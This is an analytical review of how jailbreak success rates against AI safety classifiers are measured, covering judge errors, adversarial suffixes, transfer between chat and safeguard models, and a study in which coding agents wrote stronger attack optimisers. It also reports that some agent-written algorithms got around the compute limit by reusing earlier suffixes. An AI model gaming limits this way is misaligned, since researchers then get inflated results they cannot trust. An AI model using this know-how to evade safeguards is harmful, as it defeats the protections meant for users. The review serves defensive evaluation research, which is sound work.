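Small samples can reliably distinguish two attacks only if their success rates differ widely. If each attack is tested on a different set of 40 requests and one succeeds on half of them, the other's success rate must differ by about 22 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A true difference of about 30 points would reach significance about 80% of the time. With 200 requests per attack, an observed gap of about 10 points is significant.

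Testing both attacks on the same requests makes a difference between them easier to detect, because the researcher can ignore requests on which they had the same result. Suppose attack A succeeds on 20 of 40 requests, and attack B succeeds on those 20 and 6 more. If the attacks were equally strong, each of the 6 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all 6 would favour the same attack is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. A gap of 15 points can therefore be significant in a paired test, but readers can run that test only if the paper gives the results for each request.

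These calculations treat the requests as independent, so near-duplicates make the true uncertainty larger than the interval shows. The interval also leaves out the luck involved in finding a particular suffix and any errors by the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned about this last kind of error, which is systematic, than about sampling variation. A larger test would reduce the sampling variation but would not correct the systematic error.

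### Errors in the request set and the judge

The classifier's label decides whether an attack succeeded, so measuring an evasion rate doesn't require a judge. Someone must still decide beforehand which requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the 160 requests they had borrowed, which were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline.

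Such mistakes can inflate a good classifier's measured miss rate. If 12 of the 20 requests that the company's classifier missed without an attack were in fact harmless, the classifier was right about those 12, and its true miss rate was 8 of 188, or about 4%, instead of 10%. The evasion rate under attack changes much less, from 50% to 47% (88 of 188). Attacks that rewrite the request create a further problem, because the new version may be harmless, which would make "safe" the correct label. Suffixes largely avoid this because they leave the original request in place.

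An end-to-end rate does need a judge for the answers. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. On average, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. Of the 100 answers to prompts that passed the company's classifier, 60 are harmful. The judge labels 54 of these and 4 of the other 40 as harmful, for a total of 58, which is close to the true 60. Now suppose the company retrains its chat model so that only 10 of the 100 answers are harmful. The judge labels 9 of these and 9 of the other 90 as harmful, for a total of 18, nearly twice the true number. False positives therefore distort the count most when a defence works well, because most of the answers are then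 harmless.

A researcher who knows the error rates can rearrange the formula to correct for them:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the retrained model, this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.10, which is the correct rate. But the correction works only if the error rates apply to the model and attack in question. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which attacks actually succeed 50% of the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one system, the measured rate would be 60%. If it had a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the other, the measured rate would be 46%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's error rates.

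Real judges can disagree by far more. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open chat models, using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time, and judged the answers in three ways. One attack translates requests into less widely spoken languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a known refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% according to a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% according to a Qwen3 model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers examined 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, so phrase matching was counting many answers that weren't jailbreaks.

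The Qwen3 judge wasn't always the strictest. It counted the story attack as successful in 37.3% of cases, while the fine-tuned classifier counted none.

Sampling more answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag at least one of 100 such answers about 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times with no jailbreak. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 100% and the Qwen3 judge gave 50%. Both gave 0% when the model answered each request only once. Some of the rise is probably real, because a model that refuses once may comply on another try. But the answers included incoherent and unrelated text, and without human labels we can't tell how much of the 50% is judge error.

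Attacks can also confuse the judge directly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that language models become unreliable judges under adversarial attack and examines the effect of changing the attack, the target model or the type of request. It also cites earlier evidence that improbable suffixes can confuse a judge and that models sometimes write answers that sound harmful but are deliberately false. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers may therefore do much worse on answers that a suffix produces.

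Researchers often use safeguard models as judges, which can also make the measured ASR too low. Suppose a pipeline uses Llama Guard to check answers, and the researcher uses the same version, with the same instructions and threshold, to judge the answers that get through. Llama Guard has already labeled all of those answers "safe", so the measured end-to-end ASR will be zero however harmful they are. A related model from the same developer might miss enough of the same harmful answers to understate the ASR as well, though by less.

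### Cisco's test of gpt-oss-safeguard

An attack success rate for a safeguard model may not be based on the labels the model assigns. Cisco, which sells a security product for AI systems, tested OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models alongside the ordinary gpt-oss models. It used single prompts and conversations in which the attacker could refine the request over several turns.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
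|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

Cisco's 91.84% attack success rate for the smaller safeguard model appears to measure how often the model wrote harmful text as a chatbot, rather than how often attacks evaded it as a classifier. Cisco doesn't give an exact rule for success, but it describes the aim of its attacks as eliciting prohibited content, and it says it tested the safeguard models in conversations because anyone can deploy them that way. The jailbreak test in OpenAI's own technical report also counts harmful text that the models write as chatbots.

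The test therefore doesn't show how often a jailbreak would make these models mislabel harmful content, but the results still matter to anyone who might use one as a chatbot. Both safeguard models did worse than the ordinary model of the same size, possibly because training them to classify content weakened their refusals. The multi-turn figures are higher partly because the attacker can adjust the request several times.

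Cisco doesn't identify its judge or say how many prompts it used. The multi-turn percentages match 60, 77, 78 and 90 successes out of 98 to the second decimal place, which suggests 98 conversations per model. If so, the 95% interval for 91.84% runs from about 85% to 96%, and the gap between 78.57% and 79.59% is a single conversation. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result, because the same post recommends its product, AI Defense, as protection for models like these.

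### Rating the jailbreak instead of counting successes

A success rate counts all successful jailbreaks equally, whether they produce a crude insult or help someone break into a hospital's network. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, is trying to grade this difference. In November 2026, it was seeking comments on Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the framework as a way to rank successful jailbreaks of models' cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't cover other harms such as chemical weapons.

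The framework gives every jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. The table follows the description in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one specific action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
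| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to guide the model throughout | A novice can use it with little effort, and the task runs automatically |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. Adding the scores gives a rating from low to critical, but capability gain also limits how low or high that rating can be. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak adds little unless the model can do it better. A jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain today could score 0 once freely available tools can do the same work.

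None of the four scores is a success rate, and an attack can rate high on one kind of measure and low on the other. A suffix that evades a safeguard half the time could get a low rating if the chat model's answers add nothing to what a search engine offers. One that works 2% of the time could get a high rating if it gives access to a serious capability and a program can easily retry it.

Transfer would affect the likelihood scores most. If someone publishes a suffix that works unchanged on a closed model, later attackers can copy it. An attack that needs a new search for every target would probably score lower for ease of deployment.

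The ratings depend on judgements about what attackers could already do, on which two assessors might reasonably disagree. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Anthropic, one of the Forum's founding members, published an early draft of its own severity framework in July 2026. Tom's Hardware calls the two frameworks strikingly similar.

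### What a reported rate should state

Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to define success explicitly, compare attacks using the same number of answers, validate their judges and report how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also ask them to check that the requests are harmful and to report the judge's errors separately for each target and attack. Researchers testing a safeguard classifier also need to report its threshold, its false positive rate and its results without an attack.

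All of this can fit in a short paragraph. For the invented case, the company might write:

> We optimised a separate suffix for each of 200 requests against the input classifier itself, spent one GPU-hour on each, and submitted each prompt once. Two people had confirmed that all the requests violated our policy. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts, the classifier labelled 20 requests safe without a suffix and 100 with one (50%; 95% interval 43% to 57%). Two people read the chat model's answers to those 100 and found 60 harmful, for an end-to-end ASR of 30% (24% to 37%). They considered 40 of the answers usable. We have published the result for each request.

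## How often do direct attacks on safeguard models succeed?

A transfer rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often direct attacks succeed on the same safeguard model. Suppose suffixes optimised on other models get 5% of harmful requests past a classifier. If suffixes optimised on the classifier itself get 6% past it, the classifier is robust and direct access gives an attacker almost no advantage. If they get 80% past it, the classifier is weak, and the transfer rate is low only because the attacker optimised the suffixes on other models.

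Young notes that most evaluations have focused on chat models and not the classifiers that protect them. OpenAI and Cisco both ran jailbreak tests on gpt-oss-safeguard, but they tested it as a chatbot rather than as a classifier.

### A direct attack on gpt-oss-safeguard

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, attacked the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard with white-box access. They used 40 ClearHarm requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, adding an adversarial suffix to each, and counted an attack as successful when the model labelled the request safe. Their "attack success rate" is therefore an evasion rate, as they did not test whether a chat model would then have answered the request.

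AI agents wrote the strongest attack algorithms in the experiment. The researchers gave Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 published attack methods and their results. Over 100 rounds, the agent wrote new optimisers, ran them on a single harmful request with a small computing budget, and studied the results. It did not write any suffixes itself. The researchers then ran the optimisers on the 40 test requests, which the agent had never seen. Every optimiser got the same budget per attack, 300 times the practice budget. The researchers repeated the process with a second agent that had no access to the first one's findings.

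| Optimiser | Written by | Loss on the practice request | Loss on the test requests | Evasion rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | People | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| MAC | People | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| I-GCG | People | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% | 33% to 63% |
| v53 | Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| v100 | Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% | 65% to 90% |

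I-GCG, the strongest of the published methods, got 19 of the 40 requests past the safeguard, and v100 got 32 past it. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The evidence for v100 is weakest if I-GCG succeeded on all 8 requests that v100 failed on, in which case v100 succeeded on 21 that I-GCG failed on. Even then, if the two were equally strong, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

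Across the five optimisers, a lower loss on the test requests always went with a higher evasion rate. This fits the earlier point that a low loss is more informative for a safeguard than for a chat model. Loss on the single practice request did not predict evasion rates well. TAO had the lowest practice loss but also the lowest evasion rate, so a researcher choosing by practice loss would have picked the weakest optimiser. v53 had the highest practice loss and the second-highest evasion rate.

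### How much of the 80% is selection?

Panfilov and colleagues report the optimiser with the highest evasion rate from each run of 100. They measured that rate on the same 40 requests, so the highest rates are probably due partly to chance.

Suppose 20 optimisers each had a true evasion rate of 70%. Any one of them would have about an 11% chance of succeeding on at least 32 of 40 requests. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

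$$1 - (1 - 0.11)^{20} \approx 0.90$$

An observed maximum of 80% could therefore easily come from a group of optimisers whose true success rate is 70%. The bias is probably smaller than in this example, because the agent's optimisers share much of their code and faced the same requests, so they would tend to succeed and fail together. Selection also inflates I-GCG's rate, because it was the best of 33 published methods. Testing on new requests would have shown how large these biases are.

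The second run makes it unlikely that the result was a single lucky discovery, because two agents working separately arrived at very different optimisers and both did far better than the published methods. This holds even if the exact figures of 75% and 80% are somewhat too high.

It is less clear how much the agents contributed beyond careful tuning. Panfilov and colleagues found that most of the progress came from recombining parts of existing attacks and adjusting their settings, with few new ideas. They examined tuning in a separate test, where optimisers had to make five ordinary language models produce random text. The best published method had an average loss of 3.23. Automatic tuning of the published methods lowered the best average to 2.51, and the best agent-written optimiser reached 1.85. Tuning alone could therefore achieve about half of the improvement.

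The comparison on the safeguard uses the published methods without this extra tuning, so some of the gap between 47.5% and 80% may exist only because nobody had adjusted I-GCG for this target. That would make the agents less impressive, but the safeguard would be no safer, since an attacker can also tune an algorithm.

### One suffix or forty?

The 80% result would be more serious if one suffix had got all 32 requests past the safeguard than if each request had needed its own search.

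Panfilov and colleagues don't explicitly state which it was, but they write that they optimised all methods "on a single harmful query" and evaluated them on 40 others, which suggests that they tried one suffix on every request. The losses seem to fit that reading. I-GCG reached a loss of 0.02 on the practice request but averaged 0.91 on the test requests, despite the much larger budget. A suffix that fitted one request too closely would produce this kind of gap.

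The rest of the paper suggests that each request had its own suffix. It sets the computing budget per attack, describes running each method anew on the held-out targets, and prints different suffixes for different numbered requests. If so, the "single harmful query" is the one the agent used while developing its algorithms. That query may have been easier than the others, which would explain the difference in loss.

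Separate suffixes are a much more likely interpretation, so the 80% probably does not measure universality. It also does not measure transfer, because the source and target were the same model.

### The figures changed between versions

The first version of *Claudini*, from March 2026, reported much lower rates of up to 40% for the agents' algorithms and at most 10% for existing methods. The abstract by Panfilov and colleagues on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives these figures.

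| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | At most 10% | 47.5% |
| v53 | 40% | 75% |
| Best agent-written optimiser | 40% | 80% |

The new maximum of 80% comes from the second agent's v100, but v53 also rose, from 40% to 75%. Both versions of the paper list the same label and computing budget for v53. With 40 requests, the 95% intervals would be 26% to 55% and 60% to 86%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The later version doesn't explain the change, and one of its appendices still lists v53 at 40%.

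The existing methods, including I-GCG, also improved, which a change to v53 alone would not explain. This suggests that the researchers changed something common to all the tests, such as how they ran the safeguard or which output they tried to force. But this is a guess, and anyone trying to reproduce the result will need to know what changed.

From the first version to the later one, the agents' advantage shrank as a ratio but hardly changed in percentage points. v53's success rate went from at least four times that of the best existing method to about 1.6 times, while the gap went from at least 30 percentage points to 27.5. Both versions support the conclusion that the agents wrote better attacks.

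The conclusion about the safeguard is less stable. An unexplained change raised v53's evasion rate by 35 points, more than the difference between v53 and the best published method. A reader of only the first version might have thought that gpt-oss-safeguard withstood published attacks at least 90% of the time.

Some of the agent's algorithms also achieved low losses by getting around the rules. They searched for lucky starting points, or got around the compute limit by reusing the best suffix from an earlier run. Panfilov and colleagues excluded these cases when they named v53 the best algorithm of its run. Automated attack research will need a similar check, since an attack that exceeds its compute limit can make a safeguard look weaker than it is.

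### What the attacker needed to know

Anyone can get white-box access to gpt-oss-safeguard, but its verdict also depends on the operator's written policy, which is part of the input the attack's optimiser uses to compute its loss.

If a company writes its own policy and keeps it secret, an attacker could still download the model but would have to guess the policy while optimising the suffix. The attack's success would then depend on how well the suffix carried over from the guessed policy to the real one. Panfilov and colleagues' result doesn't show how much protection a private policy would give. An attacker might find a suffix that works under many policies, much as one suffix can work on many requests.

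The experiment may also differ from a real attack in how the safeguard received its input. In a separate test on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the researchers gave the model token numbers directly instead of text. They acknowledge that some of the resulting suffixes might split into different tokens if typed as text. If they tested the safeguard the same way, a few of its failures might not occur through an ordinary text interface.

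The results table doesn't show how many of the 40 requests the safeguard would have labelled safe without a suffix. The number is probably small, because ClearHarm consists of clearly harmful requests and none of the existing methods exceeded 10% in the first version. Even a weak attack should seldom do much worse than no attack. The suffixes therefore probably account for most of the 80%.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's universal suffix for Prompt Guard 2 shows that direct attacks can also succeed on a much smaller safeguard with a narrower task. Two cases are too few to estimate how often direct attacks would succeed on a typical safeguard.

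### Searches and queries

The 80% figure is far higher than the rate Anthropic found for its newer classifiers, where paid attackers found only 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. Much of the difference arises because Panfilov and colleagues count completed searches, each of which runs the safeguard many times, while Anthropic counts individual queries.

If each of the 40 searches had tried 10,000 candidate suffixes, the 32 successes would have taken 400,000 runs of the model, or 12,500 per success. Anthropic's figure works out to 113,000 queries per vulnerability. By this hypothetical count, the two systems differ by a factor of nine, whereas the published percentages differ by a factor of about 90,000.

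Even the smaller factor doesn't measure how much stronger Anthropic's classifiers are. Anthropic's attackers had no access to the weights and had to get a harmful answer from the chat model as well as evade the classifiers, and only serious vulnerabilities counted. Any of these differences would lower their success rate against an equally strong classifier.

Keeping a model's weights private does make an attack that needs hundreds of thousands of attempts harder, because the company can charge for the attempts, record them and close the attacker's account. A direct attack may therefore be possible in principle whether the weights are public or private, but practical only when they are public.

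### Safeguards also miss prompts that nobody optimised

An attacker may not need an optimiser. Young tested ten public safeguard models on a fixed set of prompts that nobody had optimised against any of the models. About 1,300 of the prompts came from public collections. The other 145 were new, and most presented a harmful aim as part of ordinary business or research.

Every model with published results on both the public and the new prompts was less accurate on the new ones. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that some models may have learned the public benchmarks during training, or learned their style too closely, but says the data can't prove this.

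These drops are misleading for some of the models, because accuracy also includes correct labels on harmless prompts. The published counts imply that about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that labelled everything safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set. Its accuracy would drop by about 32 points, even though it detected no harmful prompts in either set.

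The published figures make it possible to estimate the results for harmful prompts alone. If *A* is a model's accuracy on the public set and *B* its accuracy on harmless prompts, the share of harmful public prompts it caught is roughly

$$\frac{1300A - 500B}{800}$$

For Qwen3Guard, *A* is 0.910 and *B* is 0.912, which gives 727 of 800, or 91%. The same calculation for the new prompts gives about 40 of 135, or 30%.

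| Model | Reported accuracy, public | Reported accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
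| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The last two columns are estimates. They assume that each model did as well on the 10 harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general, and if that is wrong, the final column could shift by several points. They also use the category counts rather than the list of sources, because that list adds up to 100 more prompts than the paper's stated total. But when combined, the two columns reproduce each model's published score on harmful prompts to within about half a point.

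The correction matters most for Llama Guard 3 8B. Its reported accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so the problem was poor detection on both sets more than a failure to generalise. Qwen3Guard's drop becomes slightly larger with the correction, at about 61 points. The three models that did best on the public prompts still lost between 39 and 61 points, so high scores on public collections didn't carry over to the new set.

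The new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as novelty, so the cause of their higher error rate is hard to identify. Across all ten models, the error rate on JailbreakBench's direct requests ranged from 8.9% to 27.8%, depending on the category. It was 56.9% on jailbreaks people shared online in 2022 and 2023, and 96.8% on the new prompts with a business framing. The shared jailbreaks are public too, so being public doesn't make a prompt easy to catch. Testing new prompts written in JailbreakBench's direct style would help separate the effects of style and novelty.

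Some of the "misses" may also be correct classifications. One example of a new attack asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access), which a classifier could reasonably label safe. The annotators agreed closely about which prompts were harmful, but people can agree on a label that doesn't fit many companies' policies.

### Missing a prompt and allowing it

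A safeguard can fail to catch a prompt without labelling it safe. Granite Guardian 3.2 caught 49.9% of the harmful prompts and labelled only 12.5% of them safe. For the remaining 38% or so, it gave no usable verdict and sometimes answered the request instead. Whether those prompts would reach the chat model depends on how the company's software handles an invalid reply. The evasion rate is 12.5% if the software blocks them and about 50% if it lets them through.

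The instructions surrounding a prompt can also change the result without any action by an attacker. Young tested five of the models with seven sets of instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while the smaller ShieldGemma's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. For a model like ShieldGemma, a success rate measured with one set of instructions may be a poor predictor of the rate in a system that uses another.

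Young also reports that smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones from the same family. For Llama Guard 3, much of this is because the smaller model flags more prompts overall, including harmless ones. The 1-billion-parameter version caught 57.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 21.8% for the larger version, but it correctly classified only 64.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 97.3%. The averages of the two rates are similar, at 60.9% for the smaller version and 59.6% for the larger one.

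### Why a high benchmark score says little about attacks

In Mistral's August 2026 comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Shieldstral tied for first place on text. According to The Decoder, both had an F1 score of 84.9%, compared with 84.0% for Qwen3Guard 8B, 69.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 54.7% for ShieldGemma 9B.

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful inputs that the model flags):

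$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A classifier's F1 score on ordinary prompts doesn't measure how well it resists attacks. Suppose a classifier receives 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and flags 170 of the harmful ones and 30 of the harmless ones. Its precision, recall and F1 score are all 85%. An attacker then adds an optimised suffix to every harmful prompt and gets 80% of them past the classifier. The classifier now flags only 40 harmful prompts, along with the same 30 harmless ones, so precision falls to 57%, recall to 20% and F1 to 30%.

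F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each prompt's score falls, not on how far an attacker would have to move the score to change the label. Two classifiers could flag the same 170 harmful prompts and have identical F1 scores, though one scores them barely above 0.5 and the other near 1. Even a score near 1 doesn't guarantee robustness, because a small change to the text may lower it a lot. Measuring robustness therefore requires attacking the classifier.

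gpt-oss-safeguard-20b can therefore be among the best models at classifying ordinary text, consistent with its place at the top of Mistral's table, and still mislabel most requests that an attacker has optimised against it. Panfilov and colleagues didn't attack Shieldstral or Qwen3Guard, so their results don't show that either would be a safer choice. Ranking the three by robustness would require attacking each directly, with the same requests and computing budget, and putting equal effort into adapting the attack to each model.

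## Do attacks transfer between chat models and safeguard models?

An attacker may be able to download only a product's chat model or only its safeguard. Whether that is enough to attack the product depends on how well attacks transfer between the two. Suffixes made for a chat model usually don't get past a competent safeguard, because the harmful request is still in plain words. Researchers have barely tested whether suffixes made for a separate safeguard also jailbreak chat models. The clearest transfer is from one safeguard to another, but the best example dates from 2024 and involves ordinary chat models used as safeguards.

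### From a classifier to the chat model

A chat model that declines some requests and answers others is in effect classifying them. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Targeting Alignment* that safety training builds a classifier into part of the model. They extracted a "surrogate classifier" that approximates the built-in one, and attacked the surrogate instead of the whole model.

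To build a surrogate, they kept only the first few of the model's layers. They took the activations **h** of the prompt's last token from the last layer they had kept, and trained a small linear classifier to predict whether the full model would refuse:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Training finds the weights **A** and *b*, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, so a surrogate with 20% of them uses about the first six.

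The researchers did this for Llama 2, Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.1 and two generations of Gemma, all with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They used AdvBench requests with harmless rewrites, and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much. For all five models, they built surrogates with F1 scores above 80% from as little as 20% of the layers. F1 here measures agreement with the chat model's own decisions, including its mistakes, so a good surrogate of Llama 2 also has to predict its refusals of 208 of the 500 harmless OR-Bench prompts.

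An F1 score of 80% is easier to reach than it sounds. Llama 2 refused 707 of the 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, so a surrogate that always predicted a refusal would have a precision of 70.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 83%. For the other four models, always predicting a refusal would score between 64% and 75%. Small surrogates also generalised less well. A surrogate trained on AdvBench with the first Gemma model needed about a fifth of the layers to reach 90% on that dataset, but about half of them to reach 90% on OR-Bench.

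The surrogates were nonetheless useful for attacks. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues first ran GCG directly on the full models:

| Chat model | Direct success, AdvBench | Direct success, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 62% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 | 66% | 63% |
| Granite 3.1 | 91% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 94% | 88% |

They then ran GCG on the surrogates and tried the resulting prompts on the full models. Prompts from a surrogate made from half of Llama 2 succeeded on the full model 70% of the time, compared with 22% for the direct attack. Half-size surrogates gave success rates above 70% for nearly all the models. A rate above 70% would also be better than the direct attack on both Gemma models, but a rate only slightly above 70% would be worse than the direct attack on Granite or Qwen.

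Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute the gain to the change of objective. An attack on the surrogate only has to make it predict compliance, whereas ordinary GCG has to make the model write one particular opening. This fits the evidence that requiring an exact wording can make an attack less effective. However, the team counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so some of the 70% may be irrelevant or useless. The surrogate attack optimises almost exactly what this judge measures, which gives it an advantage over ordinary GCG.

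The 70% and 22% rates may also not be directly comparable. The researchers tested transfer in the opposite direction, from the full model to the surrogates, using only prompts that had already worked on the full model. If they made the same selection here, the 70% leaves out attacks that failed on the surrogate, while the 22% covers every attempt. Suppose the attack succeeded on the surrogate for 60% of requests, and 70% of those prompts also worked on Llama 2. The overall rate would then be 42%, nearly double the direct rate but well short of 70%.

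This experiment is also closer to a direct attack with a better loss than to transfer in the usual sense, because the surrogate contains half the weights of the target, Llama 2, and was trained on labels taken from Llama 2's answers. Like the work on the refusal direction, it shows that an attacker can target the decision to refuse without targeting any particular text. It doesn't show that a suffix that makes Llama Guard answer "safe" would also make a chat model comply.

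The little evidence available suggests that attacks don't transfer between chat models and safeguard models. Adiletta, Adiletta and colleagues (2025) found in *Super Suffixes* that a suffix optimised only against Prompt Guard 2 could evade it, but that adding this suffix to a working jailbreak often made it less effective on the chat model. Prompt Guard 2 is a tiny classifier that tokenises text differently from the chat models they used, so a safeguard that more closely resembles its chat model might give a different result.

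### From a chat model to a safeguard

The earliest test seemed to show that suffixes made for chat models also defeat safeguards. In *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) optimised GCG suffixes on three open chat models and ran the prompts through two existing classifiers, OpenAI's Moderation API and the BAD classifier, which Facebook's AI researchers had built to detect unsafe dialogue. On Vicuna, the attacks succeeded 90.8% of the time with no classifier and about 84% of the time with either one in place.

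But Kim and colleagues also tested the requests with no suffix and with ten random words added. Their results for Falcon, the chat model most willing to answer harmful requests without an attack, make it possible to calculate how many otherwise successful prompts each classifier blocked. The last column gives results for a classifier they trained themselves, partly on prompts with added random words and punctuation.

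| Text added to the request | BAD | Moderation API | Classifier trained with random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 3% | 64% |
| Ten random words | 7% | 4% | 67% |
| Optimised suffix | 15% | 7% | 68% |

The Moderation API missed nearly every prompt, with or without a suffix. BAD did reasonably well on plain requests, but adding ten random words hurt it even more than adding an optimised suffix, so its failures seem to come from a general weakness to unfamiliar text rather than from GCG's optimisation against Falcon. The classifier trained with random strings blocked about two thirds of the prompts in all three cases. Falcon answered a different set of requests in each row, so small differences mean little, but the results show no sign that optimising a suffix on the chat model helped the suffix evade the classifier.

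Newer safeguards are better at catching these prompts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 defences on a large collection of attacks, including GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna-13B. According to a summary by Adiletta and colleagues, safeguard models generally detected the GCG suffixes well. In the main test, Llama Guard 2 caught 73.3% of all 1,844 harmful prompts and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 caught 91.6%. Those prompts also included plain requests and several other kinds of jailbreak, so these aren't detection rates for suffixes. Llama Guard 2 flagged a similar share, 71.6%, when Cai and colleagues gave it AutoDAN prompts made for Llama 3.

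It makes sense that a safeguard would catch most of these prompts, since the suffix leaves the request readable. If someone asks for help stealing parcels from a neighbour's porch and adds twenty meaningless tokens, a reader can still tell what the person wants. The optimisation didn't reward the suffix for hiding the request from a content classifier.

The suffix also sits in a different position in a safeguard's input. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found that GCG suffixes depend on dominating the template tokens immediately after them, but in a safeguard such as Llama Guard, further instructions come between the conversation and the verdict. This extra text may weaken the suffix. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experimenter could by moving the suffix within the safeguard's input.

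Attacks that change the request should be harder for a safeguard model to catch. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B with an 8-billion-parameter safeguard model in place. One attack added fluent sentences but left the request unchanged. Its success rate was 74% without the safeguard and 3% with it. The other used a language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and it succeeded 19% of the time with the safeguard, despite having about one thirtieth of the search budget. These aren't transfer rates, because both attacks took the defence into account. The attacks also differ in other ways, but the gap in success rates is what one would expect if the safeguard relied on recognising the original request.

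Suffixes can fool a safeguard even when the request stays readable. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested five safeguards with suffixes intended to bypass such models. It used only examples that all five had flagged without an attack, so their ordinary misses can't explain the result. The average success rate was above 60% for two of them and above 90% for a version of Granite Guardian. Together with the direct attacks on gpt-oss-safeguard, this suggests that chat-model suffixes fail against safeguards because they aren't intended to bypass them, not because safeguards resist suffixes in general.

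### When the suffix gives the attack away

Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect signs of a jailbreak rather than harmful subject matter, so adding a suffix to a prompt can make it easier to flag. Adiletta and colleagues tested it on requests for malicious code. On average, it assigned the requests alone a 0.76 probability of being benign. With suffixes optimised on one of five chat models, the average fell to between 0.29 and 0.52, depending on the chat model.

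We can't tell from an average score how many prompts the detector would block. At a threshold of 0.5, an average of 0.45 could mean that 45% of prompts get through, if 45 in 100 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, or that none do, if every prompt scored 0.45. But these suffixes did shift Prompt Guard 2's scores against the attacker. In December 2025, Adiletta and colleagues showed that an attacker can produce suffixes that defeat both a chat model and Prompt Guard 2 by optimising against the two jointly.

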